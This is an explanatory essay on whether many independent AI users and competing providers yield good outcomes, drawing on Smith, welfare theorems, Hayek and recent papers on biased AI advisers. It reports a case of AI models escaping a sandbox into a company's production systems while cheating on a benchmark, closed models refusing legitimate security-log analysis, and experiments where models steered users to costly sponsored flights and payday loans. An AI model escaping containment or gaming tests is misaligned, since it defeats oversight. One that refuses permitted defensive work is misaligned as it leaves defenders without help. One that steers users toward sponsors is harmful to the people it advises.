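# Can Many Independent Users of AI Add Up to Good Outcomes, as in a Market?

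## The claim and the conditions it depends on

Supporters of the market argument for artificial intelligence (AI) believe that AI is safest and most useful under decentralised use, where very many people and organisations each decide how to use it for their own ends, with no central body choosing for them. They expect competition to weed out bad products and the well-meaning majority to keep malicious users in check, much as buyers and sellers settle on prices that nobody planned. Critics reply that markets give good results only under certain conditions, some of which may not hold for AI. The dispute matters in practice because governments are deciding whether to restrict AI models that anyone can download.

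The best-known version of the claim dates from December 2015, when OpenAI, now the company behind ChatGPT, launched as a small non-profit laboratory. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to reach people as broadly and evenly as possible. The original sentence may have included a safety condition. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, quotes it as ending "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site omits "safely".

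OpenAI's two co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, explained their thinking in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted and disputed in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*. Musk described two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and said "We think probably many is good", especially if each AI extended an individual's will. Altman wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, rather than "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". Levy asked: "If I'm Dr. Evil and I use it, won't you be empowering me?" Musk said the founders had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that similarly "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors".

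Altman's sentence is a little garbled, but he was clearly comparing a world with one overwhelmingly powerful AI to a world with many AIs. If the single AI malfunctions or someone malicious gets hold of it, nothing is left to counteract it, whereas in a world with many AIs the others could. The claim that many AIs are safer than one is weaker than the claim that many AIs are safe, and easier to defend. The weaker claim still rests on an analogy with human society, which holds only if no single AI is far stronger than the rest and the others can stop an attack before the damage is done. The AIs also have to do what their owners want, and Alexander thought this was the condition in doubt.

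This kind of reasoning draws on the "invisible hand" of the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith, who used the image narrowly. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith was attacking tariffs and import bans, and his example was a merchant deciding where to put his money. At equal or nearly equal profit, the merchant prefers to trade at home, where he can watch his capital and knows better whom to trust. Smith described an Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon and pays to unload and reload part of it in Amsterdam, just to have some of it in view. A merchant who keeps his money at home then puts it wherever the product will fetch the most, because that is how he profits. A nation's yearly revenue is the exchange value of everything it produces, so a merchant who raises the value of his own part raises the total. The invisible hand leads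 him to increase the nation's revenue, though he intends only his own security and gain.

Smith wrote that self-interest "frequently", not always, serves society better than good intentions do. He also argued that a person on the spot can judge his own affairs much better than any statesman can judge them for him, and this point applies to AI better than the invisible hand does. In the same chapter, *Of Restraints Upon the Importation from Foreign Countries*, he made an exception for the Navigation Act, which favoured British ships in Britain's own trade. He thought the Act bad for commerce but praised it because he ranked defence far above opulence. An AI model that can break into computer networks seems closer to the case of the Navigation Act than to that of the Amsterdam merchant's corn. Economists later turned Smith's general idea into the first welfare theorem, which states assumptions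 that his passage does not supply.

### The claim in 2026

The current version of the argument is mostly about who may hold a copy of an AI model. A modern model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model performs well. A provider is a company or group that trains a model or offers access to it. Some providers release open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and modify it. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights, so customers can use the model only through the provider, which can monitor their use and withdraw their access.

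On 24 July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and twenty-four other companies and organisations published a joint statement defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Eight days before the statement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked among the most capable in the world. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, reported that Washington was debating whether to restrict such models, and that a White House adviser had accused Moonshot of copying an American one. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the statement as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open weights in the United States.

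The signatories argue that if many organisations can build on and deploy an advanced model, competition spreads from the model developers to cloud services, chips and applications. They say this lowers costs and keeps the gains of AI from ending up "concentrated in a few hands". They also argue that customers gain control, because an organisation that runs its own copy keeps its own data, adapts the model to its own work, and need not worry about depending on one supplier. Both arguments would be familiar to Smith and apply beyond AI.

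On security, the signatories write that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to detect and simulate attacks. They also write that many teams looking at an open model will find and fix more flaws than one team would. They add that closed models are not safe by default. Outsiders may be unable to tell when a closed model has failed, and a world that relies on a few such models has a few "single points of failure", parts whose breakdown brings down the whole system.

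An incident from the same month gives some support to the argument about defence. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so the company used open models that it could run itself. At least one defender, then, needed a model that no provider could switch off. But the case does not show that defenders have the advantage when everyone has the same model, since an attacker can download it too. The signatories claim only that defenders without access would be worse off, which is a much weaker claim than Altman's prediction that the many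 would stop the few.

The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because after release the developer can no longer control the weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects on the same grounds, arguing that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable because nobody can revoke or update them. The signatories answer with a comparison to open-source software, where public code has often proved more secure than secret code. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can read a line of code and see what it does, but nobody can yet read billions of weights that way. The statement also contains no figures, so it doesn't show how large the benefits or risks are.

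Smith had little patience with merchants who "affected to trade for the public good", and it is fair to ask what the signatories sell. Axios draws the line between companies that supply hardware, which gain from every additional model, and laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn their money by selling access to models that only they hold. A reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, went through the names one at a time:

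- Nvidia sells the chips, and in March 2026 it announced a plan to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, in the hope of making its hardware the industry's standard.
- Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computing power, and a supply of open models protects it from dependence on a single closed one.
- Meta gives away its Llama models, which undercuts what closed rivals can charge.
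- The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups, few of which could afford to train a large model from scratch.

The same logic seemed at first to explain who had not signed. On the day of publication, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the closed-model leaders with the most to gain from a crackdown. 吕 added that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations that depended on closed models. But OpenAI had signed by 25 July, when Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed it among 32 signatories. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* appeared the same day. Google signed over the weekend. By 3 August, the copy on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026),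 listed more than 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

Commercial interest is therefore only a loose predictor of who signed, perhaps because the text doesn't oblige signatories to publish any weights. OpenAI and Google still offer mostly closed models. In June the US government pulled Anthropic's model Fable 5, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, notes that Anthropic made the same argument at the time as the statement it has now declined to sign. The episode also illustrates a single point of failure, since customers who reach a model only through its provider have no backup copy.

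None of this shows whether the signatories are right. A claim can be true even if a chipmaker profits from it, and Amodei's company also profits from the policy he prefers.

### Three things called decentralised

People on both sides use "decentralised" to mean at least three different things: many users, many providers, or many holders of a model's weights. Any one of these can exist without the others.

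Suppose that a billion people use AI, and that each of them uses one of three closed models. This world is highly decentralised if we count users, since a billion people each decide what to ask and what to do with the answer, without a central planner. But only three companies provide the models, and the same three hold the weights. If the users divide evenly, about 333 million people rely on each model. A flaw in how one model answers a medical question can then produce the same wrong answer for any of those 333 million who ask it, and a policy change at one company alters what all of its users can do, though none of them chose the change.

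If one of the three companies then publishes its model's weights, thousands of organisations may hold a copy within days. Some of them will sell access to it, which adds providers competing on price and terms of service. The number of users may not change. The medical flaw stays in each copy unless somebody notices it and retrains that copy, and the company can no longer correct every copy at once.

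Much of the confusion in the debate comes from switching between these meanings. Altman told Levy in 2015 that anything OpenAI developed would be "open source and useable by everyone", which means many holders. Today OpenAI has very many users but keeps most of its weights private. Smith's argument about local knowledge supports having many users but doesn't address who should own the systems they use. The joint statement is about many holders and, through them, many providers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, endorsed it on the further ground that openness keeps power from concentrating, which is also an argument about holders. So proving that competition between providers lowers prices would not show that publishing weights is safe, and showing that published weights are seriously dangerous would not justify stopping a billion people from using closed models.

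### Eight conditions

Smith's Amsterdam merchant illustrates what has to be true for self-interest to add up to good outcomes. In an ordinary market he has rivals, so a customer he cheats can go elsewhere. He soon learns whether his corn sold. If he misjudged the price in Lisbon, another merchant may well have guessed differently. His captain sails where he is told. Over the years, traders who deliver sound corn take business from those who don't. The merchant bears the losses from a bad voyage himself, and a convoy can usually fight off pirates. Amsterdam can survive his bankruptcy, and he isn't rich enough to buy the city council.

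Put a person or firm using AI in the merchant's place and each of those comfortable facts becomes an open question. The market argument for AI needs all of the following to hold, at least roughly:

1. Providers compete: users can leave a provider that serves them badly, and the provider loses by it.
2. Users get feedback: they learn how a decision turned out in time to change the next one.
3. Errors are independent: one user's mistakes do not predict another's.
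4. Agents serve their users: an AI system that searches, buys or negotiates for someone pursues what that person wants.
5. Selection favours what serves people: the practices, firms and AI systems that spread fastest are also good for people.
6. Deciders bear the costs: the harm from a choice does not fall mainly on people who had no part in it.
7. Harms are bounded and reversible: society survives the worst attacks and mistakes, can undo the damage and learns from it.
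8. Power stays spread out: control over AI, and over the gains from it, does not collect in a few hands.

No real market meets all of these conditions perfectly, and the damage depends on which condition fails. When people don't bear the harm their choices cause, a tax or a liability rule can often fix the problem while still letting everyone choose for themselves. Competition and feedback can't repair irreversible harm, because they correct mistakes only after they happen. Altman also had in mind a comparison with centralised alternatives. A single provider or a government agency makes mistakes too, and everyone who depends on it shares them, so a failed condition counts against decentralised use only to the extent that some other arrangement would do better.

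## What economics proves about self-interested choices

The first welfare theorem is the closest economists have come to proving that Smith was right about self-interest. It applies to an economy in competitive equilibrium, where each person buys what they like best among the things they can afford, each firm chooses its most profitable plan, and supply equals demand for every good at the going prices. The theorem shows that this outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other feasible arrangement would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

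The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. Markets are complete. As the lecture notes *GE Analysis* (2025) define it, every relevant good trades at a publicly known price.
2. Everyone is a price-taker. People and firms treat prices as outside their control, which is reasonable when each of them is small compared with the market.
3. There are no externalities, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people who took no part in the decision.
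4. Wants are never satiated. Whatever a person already has, some slightly different bundle of goods would please them more.

Quint (2014), in *Some Beautiful Theorems with Beautiful Proofs*, proves the theorem by contradiction in about a page. Suppose it is false. Then in some equilibrium there is another way to produce and share out the goods that at least one person, Bob, strictly prefers and nobody likes less. At the equilibrium prices, Bob's new bundle must cost more than the one he bought, or he would have bought it instead. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. If it cost less, they could have made themselves happier by buying it and spending the change on a little more of something, so their original choice wouldn't have been their best. Only this step requires that wants be insatiable. In total, the new bundles therefore cost more than the old ones.

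People start with the same possessions in both cases, so the extra value must come from what firms produce. If p is the list of prices, y the old total production and y′ the new, then p·y′ > p·y. At least one firm could therefore have earned a higher profit by producing its part of y′ instead. But in equilibrium every firm already earns as much profit as it can, so the better arrangement can't exist.

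The proof does not require people to be generous or to know anything beyond the prices and their own preferences. However, its notation assumes that every good has a price, which rules out missing markets, and that each person's satisfaction depends only on the goods that person consumes, which rules out externalities. Neither problem therefore appears in the proof.

### Three buyers and three sellers

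Suppose three people each want an hour of AI use, which they value at $10, $7 and $4. Three sellers can each supply one hour, at costs of $2, $5 and $8. At any price between $5 and $7, the $10 and $7 buyers want to buy and the sellers with costs of $2 and $5 want to sell, so two trades take place. The buyers get $17 of value from hours that cost $7 to supply, a gain of $10. Within that range, the price only affects how buyers and sellers split the gain. At $5.50 the buyers get $6 of it, and at $6.50 they get $4.

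No other set of trades produces a larger total gain. A third trade would supply an hour that costs $8 to someone who values it at $4, which would waste $4. If the $4 buyer got the second hour instead of the $7 buyer, the total gain would fall to $7. The two would then undo the mistake, because both would gain if the $7 buyer bought the hour from the $4 buyer for $5.50.

Now suppose that one company owns all three machines and has to charge everyone the same price. At $7 it sells two hours and makes a profit of $7. At $10 it sells only one hour but makes $8. So it charges $10, and the person who would have paid $7 goes without an hour that costs $5 to supply. The total gain drops from $10 to $8. Everybody is as self-interested as before, and the theorem no longer applies only because the company can now set the price.

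### What Pareto efficiency leaves out

A Pareto-efficient outcome can be awful. If one person owned everything and wanted to keep it, the outcome would be efficient, since nobody else could gain except at the owner's expense.

People's wants also affect the outcome only to the extent that they can pay. The buyer who would pay at most $4 for the hour may need it more than anyone. Perhaps she has only $4 to spare and wants help understanding a letter from her hospital, while the $10 buyer wants a funny poem for a birthday. The $10 buyer gets the hour, and the result is efficient in the theorem's sense.

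The second welfare theorem offers a partial remedy. Under stricter assumptions, every Pareto-efficient outcome is an equilibrium for some starting distribution of wealth. A society that dislikes the result could therefore, in principle, redistribute wealth first and then let people trade, but someone would have to carry out the redistribution.

The theorem also covers only economies that have reached an equilibrium. Quint writes in his notes that "nobody knows where prices come from", and some economies have no equilibrium. In his example, two people each start with one unit of each of two goods. One of them values the goods only in matched pairs, so she never wants to trade. The other wants as much as possible of a single good and doesn't care which, so he always wants to trade, and no prices can make their plans compatible.

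### Hayek's argument about knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought this style of analysis skipped the main problem. The theorem takes everyone's wants, resources and techniques as given, but Hayek (1945) pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind ever has all these facts. They are scattered among many people, who each know bits such as which machine is idle or who has surplus stock. One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty.

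Hayek conceded that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But he thought statistics could not give a planner knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decision, a point Smith had already made about merchants.

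But the man on the spot knows very little about the rest of the world. Hayek's more original claim was that prices supply the information he lacks. Hayek compared the price system to "a system of telecommunications". If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive. Its users cut back or switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes more expensive too, and the effect spreads. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin, and hardly any of them know, or need to know, why it became scarce.

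Hayek claimed only that prices move people in the right direction, not that the result is perfect. Unlike the welfare theorem, his argument still holds when one firm has some power over its prices. But it proves less than the theorem, because he gave no way to measure how well prices guide people, and his conclusion depends on a comparison with the planners of 1945, who worked with paper forms.

A nurse who decides for herself how to use AI can draw on what she knows about her own ward. But Hayek's explanation of how she would take everyone else's circumstances into account works only where there are prices.

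### Could AI collect the knowledge instead?

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), written for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on very powerful AI, argues that AI undermines Hayek's premise. It starts by asking whether a café chain's head office or its local managers should own the cafés.

A manager who owns her café still has it if she falls out with head office, so she has more reason to put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. As long as only she has that knowledge, the café is useless without her, so head office gains nothing by owning it, and total output is higher if she does. This reasoning turns Hayek's argument into a model of ownership. But if AI can extract what she knows from sales records and transcripts, head office can own that knowledge along with the ovens and coordinate all its cafés.

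In the model, the coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which joint direction raises the return on a manager's effort, and the autonomy parameter, α, is the share of the ordinary return that she could get by herself. With two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If a manager could get half the ordinary return by herself, for example, this guarantee requires coordination to multiply returns by more than 2.5.

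Head office also needs the capacity to use what it collects. If there are N cafés and it can keep track of only K of them, λ has to exceed (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)) to guarantee that central ownership wins. With a hundred cafés and α still at one half, coordination would have to multiply returns about fifteenfold if head office can follow only ten cafés, but only by about 1.5 if AI lets it follow all hundred.

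Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite retail as early evidence. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to decide when each shop should mix dough or hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. This fits the model, but most of it happened before modern AI, and firms also grow for reasons unrelated to information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also say the trend need not continue.

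A large firm that centralises decisions within a market differs from a planner who replaces the market. Walmart replaced the judgment of many shopkeepers, but it still buys flour at a market price and loses customers if it charges too much. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also acknowledge that if AI makes head office's expertise easy to copy, an independent café owner can have it too. They still expect centralisation to win where coordination brings large gains, but accept that people on the spot may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, and that laws may require a human to decide.

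In a 2023 column for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu called the hope that AI could run a planned economy a superficial answer to Hayek. In his reading, Hayek cared most about how people adapt to change and create new information, so processing existing data faster doesn't answer his objection to planning. Acemoglu also argued that planners can use good information to do harm. In his account, Stalin knew enough about Ukraine's harvests in the early 1930s and used that knowledge to take as much grain as possible while five million people starved.

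Acemoglu was more worried about the AI companies. If a large share of humanity gets its information from the same model, the economy's knowledge is centralised even without a planning ministry. He concluded that decentralisation is still worth having but may now need regulation to protect it, which is roughly the reverse of what people usually take from Hayek. This challenge seems more pressing because it doesn't depend on AI ever being able to plan an economy.

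### Traders who bid at random

In 1993 Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment whose traders, unlike Hayek's man on the spot, had no sense at all. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder 2022) traces the experiment to a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students wrote programs to trade against each other. The students wanted to compete against a program by Sunder, their teacher, so he and Gode wrote one with a single line of code.

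The market was a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Sellers running the program asked a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers running it bid a random price between zero and the good's value to them. The program had no memory or strategy. Twelve copies, six buying and six selling, captured about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, virtually the same as human students in the same market. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result, but none of the several bugs they found changed it.

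*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that random traders who were free to make losing trades did worse, capturing about 90 percent. Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses a budget constraint and concluded that the auction's efficiency comes much more from its rules than from the traders' intelligence.

The three-buyer example helps explain why. The $4 buyer can never bid more than $4, so she'll usually lose to someone who may bid up to $10. If two buyers value the hour almost equally, the one who values it less wins more often, but the loss is small. In a simplified model, Gode and Sunder calculated how much each rule contributes. Without any price system, expected efficiency can fall to zero. If bids are binding and the highest bid wins, it is at least 75 percent, and letting sellers name prices too raises the minimum to 81 percent.

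Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could enforce such a budget. The organisers don't know what a good is worth to a buyer, and they have no reason to stop her from bringing more money than that. Gode and Sunder had in effect programmed their traders never to trade at a loss, which is a small piece of rationality in the trader and not a rule of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat also found that prices never settled when the traders were random. The typical standard deviation was 8.5, compared with 1.7 when the traders were people.

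They seem to be right about the budget, though Sunder considers refusing a loss such a weak form of rationality that it hardly differs from a budget. The result also depends on a rule that few had noticed. In the original experiment, every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, so traders kept getting new chances to name a price. In *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008) ran the auction with 200 random traders, who captured 91 percent of the possible gains on average. When old offers were left standing, so that each trader got only one chance, the figure fell to 50 percent. A small change in the rules can therefore greatly reduce what a market achieves.

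This is somewhat encouraging for decentralised use of AI, because users needn't be experts if the rules are good. But even the least intelligent of these traders knew exactly what the good was worth to it. Someone who pays for AI tax advice may not find out what it was worth until the tax office writes to them, and may never find out.

### When people don't know what they are buying

*Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) examines economies where people lack information or some markets are missing. It shows that the equilibrium in these economies is rarely even a constrained Pareto optimum, the best a government could achieve with the same gaps in information as everyone else. Some tax could almost always leave everyone better off.

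Suppose a thousand drivers share a car insurance pool, and the insurer can't see who drinks before driving. An evening's drinks are worth $5 more to a driver than they cost, but they add $20 to the claims the pool can expect. Her own premium goes up by only two cents, so she drinks. If all thousand drivers do the same, each pays $20 in extra premiums for $5 of enjoyment. A tax on alcohol just high enough to deter them would leave each driver $15 better off, and the tax collector wouldn't need to know who was driving.

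Economists disagree about how general the result is. *Information and economic efficiency* (Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1994) discusses a rival set of papers that find such economies constrained efficient, and traces the dispute to different assumptions. In *Pareto Optima and Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Prescott and Townsend found that competitive markets for contracts can be efficient under moral hazard, where one party can't see how carefully the other behaves after they sign. But they found that a price system has trouble efficiently handling adverse selection, where one party knows more than the other before signing, as when a customer knows he is a bad risk.

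AI use has both problems. A provider usually knows more than its customers about where its model fails, and it often can't see what they do with the output. So the welfare theorem alone can't justify an unregulated market in AI. Greenwald and Stiglitz's result doesn't justify central planning either, because even if a helpful tax exists, a government may not find it or choose it.

### Where AI use has no price

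When tin becomes more expensive, its users learn that it is scarce and get a reason to use less. Some AI use works this way. If computing power runs short, providers can charge more, and people who use a large model to sort email may switch to a small one.

Most effects of a prompt, or of an AI agent's action, don't affect the user's bill. Suppose a job-seeker pays $5 to have an AI agent send 500 applications. If 500 recruiters each spend five minutes reading one, he has used more than forty hours of other people's time, and he would pay the same $5 if each spent an hour. Benefits can go unpriced too. A programmer who uses AI to find and report a flaw in widely used software may save strangers a lot of money, but that doesn't lower her bill.

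Other mechanisms can do part of what a price does. A court can make someone pay for damage, though perhaps years later. A recruiter can install a filter to save time, but the applicant won't learn from it that he was wasting her time, and he may well respond by sending a thousand applications. A price would let him know that recruiters' time has become scarce and give him a reason to use less of it.

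## Competition between AI providers

A customer who can switch sellers has some power over them, even where prices convey little information. But an AI provider also gives advice, and it may have its own preferences about what the customer does. A drug company, for example, could offer doctors a model that is excellent at diagnosis but steers them towards the company's own pills. So the market argument requires competition to do more than lower prices. It must lead several providers, none of which fully shares the user's interests, to serve her about as well as a single provider that fully shared them.

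A single biased adviser can be useless. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, analyse an AI that knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and whose goal is to make the user answer yes as often as possible. Suppose a roofing company's AI inspects 100 roofs. Everyone knows that 30 need replacing, but only the AI can tell which. The company sells the most roofs if the AI says "replace" to the 30 owners who need a new roof and to 30 of the 70 who don't. An owner who is told this has a 50% chance of needing a new roof, which is just enough to make her buy. The AI correctly tells the other 40 owners that their roofs are fine. As a result, 70 owners make the right decision, the same number as if everyone had ignored the AI and bought nothing.

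Yachbes and Tardos prove that the user gains nothing whenever the questions are unrelated. If the answers are related, she may gain something, but she never gets more than one and a half times as many right as she would alone.

### Several biased advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes when the user has several such advisers. The user, Alice, has to choose an action a without knowing the state of the world y, such as which disease a patient has. Her utility u(a, y) measures how good the result is for her. Each of k providers has its own utility Uᵢ(a, y), which also depends on what Alice does. The providers in this model care only about influencing her action, not about whether she picks them.

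Each provider first commits to a rule for how its model will answer, much as a company does when it trains and releases a model. Alice then learns what the rules are like, decides whom to ask and how, and acts. The providers are in equilibrium when none could do better by changing only its own rule.

The main assumption is that there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state:

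| w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

The convex hull condition holds if some weighted mix of the providers' aims is within ε of Alice's own. The convex hull is the set of all such mixes. No single provider's aims have to be close to Alice's, and she doesn't need to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants the best treatment for her patients and consults models that also favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the right drug is worth 7 points to the doctor and the wrong one 3. Provider A shares her concern for patients but gains 3 extra points when she prescribes drug A and loses 3 when she prescribes drug B. Provider B has the opposite bias.

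| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Provider A | Provider B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 7 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| A | B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | A | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B | B | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Each provider wants its own drug prescribed to every patient. But the average of the two providers' columns exactly matches the doctor's column, so ε is zero.

Now suppose that half the patients need each drug, and that the doctor prescribes A out of habit when she has no useful advice. If both providers keep her ignorant, she averages 5 points, Provider A gets 8 and Provider B gets 2. If Provider B tells her the truth instead, every patient gets the right drug and Provider B's score rises to 7. Provider A's score falls to 7, but Provider A can't make the doctor forget what she has learned.

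The general proof works the same way. The doctor's score always equals the average of the providers' scores, so if she gets 5 when the truth would give her 7, the providers also average 5 when they could average 7. At least one of them must gain by switching to the truth, so they weren't in equilibrium. If the mix matches the doctor's aims only to within ε, the comparison can be off by ε on each side, and she may lose up to 2ε.

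For a user to benefit from consulting advisers with opposite biases, the advisers also need to respond to each other. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears a prosecutor who always prefers a conviction and a defence lawyer who always prefers an acquittal. Four of the six defendants are guilty. If each lawyer argues as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor calls all six guilty, and the judge learns nothing from him. The defence lawyer calls the two innocent defendants and two of the guilty ones innocent, and the judge acquits all four. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would prove those two guilty, raising the number of convictions from two to four. Real AI companies may or may not respond to each other in this way on any given topic.

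### What the theorems assume about the user

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems that compare Alice's result with what a perfectly aligned provider could have given her. The simplest assumes that Alice consults every provider and reasons perfectly about what they tell her. It also assumes that an aligned model could teach her which action is best, which is plausible if a model can pass on what it knows. Under these assumptions, her result in every equilibrium is at most 2ε worse than the aligned one.

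Another theorem allows for a less calculating Alice. At each turn she honestly reports how good she thinks each action is, and in the end she chooses better actions more often, but not always the best one. The theorem makes up for this weaker assumption with a stronger one, that her information and the providers' information overlap, like the readings of two thermometers in the same room. It doesn't cover information that is useful only in combination, like the two halves of a safe's code. Under these assumptions, Alice does nearly as well as if she had known everything the providers know, provided that the conversation lasts long enough. With two possible actions, the paper's formulas require about 120 trillion rounds to guarantee, with 95 percent probability, that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations may settle much sooner, but the theorem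 doesn't guarantee it.

The remaining theorem seems closest to how organisations buy AI. Alice tries every provider, works out which one would serve her best on average, and uses only that one. She again gets at least the aligned result minus 2ε, this time however much or little a model can convey to her, but she must rank the providers correctly.

### How well the condition fits

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixes of AI models come closer to a user than any single model does. One test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The "user" was GPT-4.1 mini, instructed to judge each scenario like an ordinary person with common sense. They had a larger model reword this instruction 100 times and treated each version as a slightly misaligned adviser. With all 100 advisers available, the best weighted mix had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single adviser's.

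They repeated the exercise with film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, where the target was human viewers' average score. The squared error fell by about 71 percent, or 75 percent if the weights didn't have to add up to one. A 52 percent drop in squared error is only about a 31 percent drop in typical error, and a 75 percent drop cuts typical error in half. A plain average of the advisers did poorly in both tests, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser.

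The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains Americans' answers to opinion surveys and nine language models' answers to the same questions. For 50 randomly chosen people from each of four surveys, the best mix of models again came closer to a person's answers than the best single model did, and adding models generally helped.

Of the three tests, ETHICS is the weakest evidence about real markets. GPT-4.1 mini played both the user and all 100 advisers, so any bias in the model affected both and couldn't show up as an error. All three tests also measure average error, whereas the theorems require the mix to be close for every action in every state.

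Finally, the team simulated the game in which Alice picks a single provider, using small tables of utilities with five or six advisers. The simulated advisers took turns changing their rules until none could gain by another change. Alice always got at least what the theorem guarantees, and usually more. In most cases, adding a second adviser helped her significantly. The advisers were optimisation routines, so the simulation checks the mathematics but provides little evidence about how companies behave.

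There is less evidence from the actual market. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also pushed companies to build better alignment tools. He cites Petri, an automated auditor that tests models in realistic scenarios for deception, flattery, sabotage and similar behaviour. Over 2025, scores for misaligned behaviour fell at Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI also made progress, but Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether". Since xAI faced the same competition, competition alone can't explain which companies improved.

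### Biases that all providers share

Suppose both of the doctor's providers take money from the maker of drug A. Every mix of their aims then contains the same bias. If they keep the doctor ignorant, she prescribes A to everyone and each provider gets 8 points, but each would get only 7 if they told her the truth. Neither has any reason to tell her, so the doctor stays at 5 points however many providers of this kind enter the market. The best available ε is 3, so the theorem guarantees her only 7 − 6 = 1 point, which is less than she gets by guessing.

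*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) describes a similar pattern in economics. In its model, a decision-maker never benefits from consulting a second expert whose bias points the same way as the first one's, and always benefits if the second bias points the opposite way. An earlier version of the paper adds that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value". Collina and colleagues' result is more optimistic, because in their model even enormous biases do no harm as long as they cancel. The results seem to differ because Collina and colleagues' providers are committed to the rules they have released, while Krishna and Morgan's experts can say whatever suits them at the time.

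Advertising is an obvious source of shared bias. *Monetizing Intelligence* notes that a sponsored product comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well, and that a more capable model is also better at matching ads to people. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, mostly small or old, by adding a mild instruction in favour of certain sponsors. When asked for help booking a flight, ten open-weight models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price in 46.9 percent of trials on average, and two OpenAI models did so in 53 percent.

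The same team then had users describe serious money troubles to assistants instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The open-weight models promoted such a loan in 95.8 percent of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of their trials. Competition between lenders could cancel a bias towards one lender over another, but not the bias towards borrowing that all lenders share.

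The drug companies have a bias like this too, since both would rather sell a pill than have the doctor prescribe exercise. The theorem then no longer guarantees good advice for a patient who needs exercise. He may still get it, because each company may prefer exposing the other's useless pill to letting it sell. The convex hull condition is enough to protect users, but they may sometimes do well without it.

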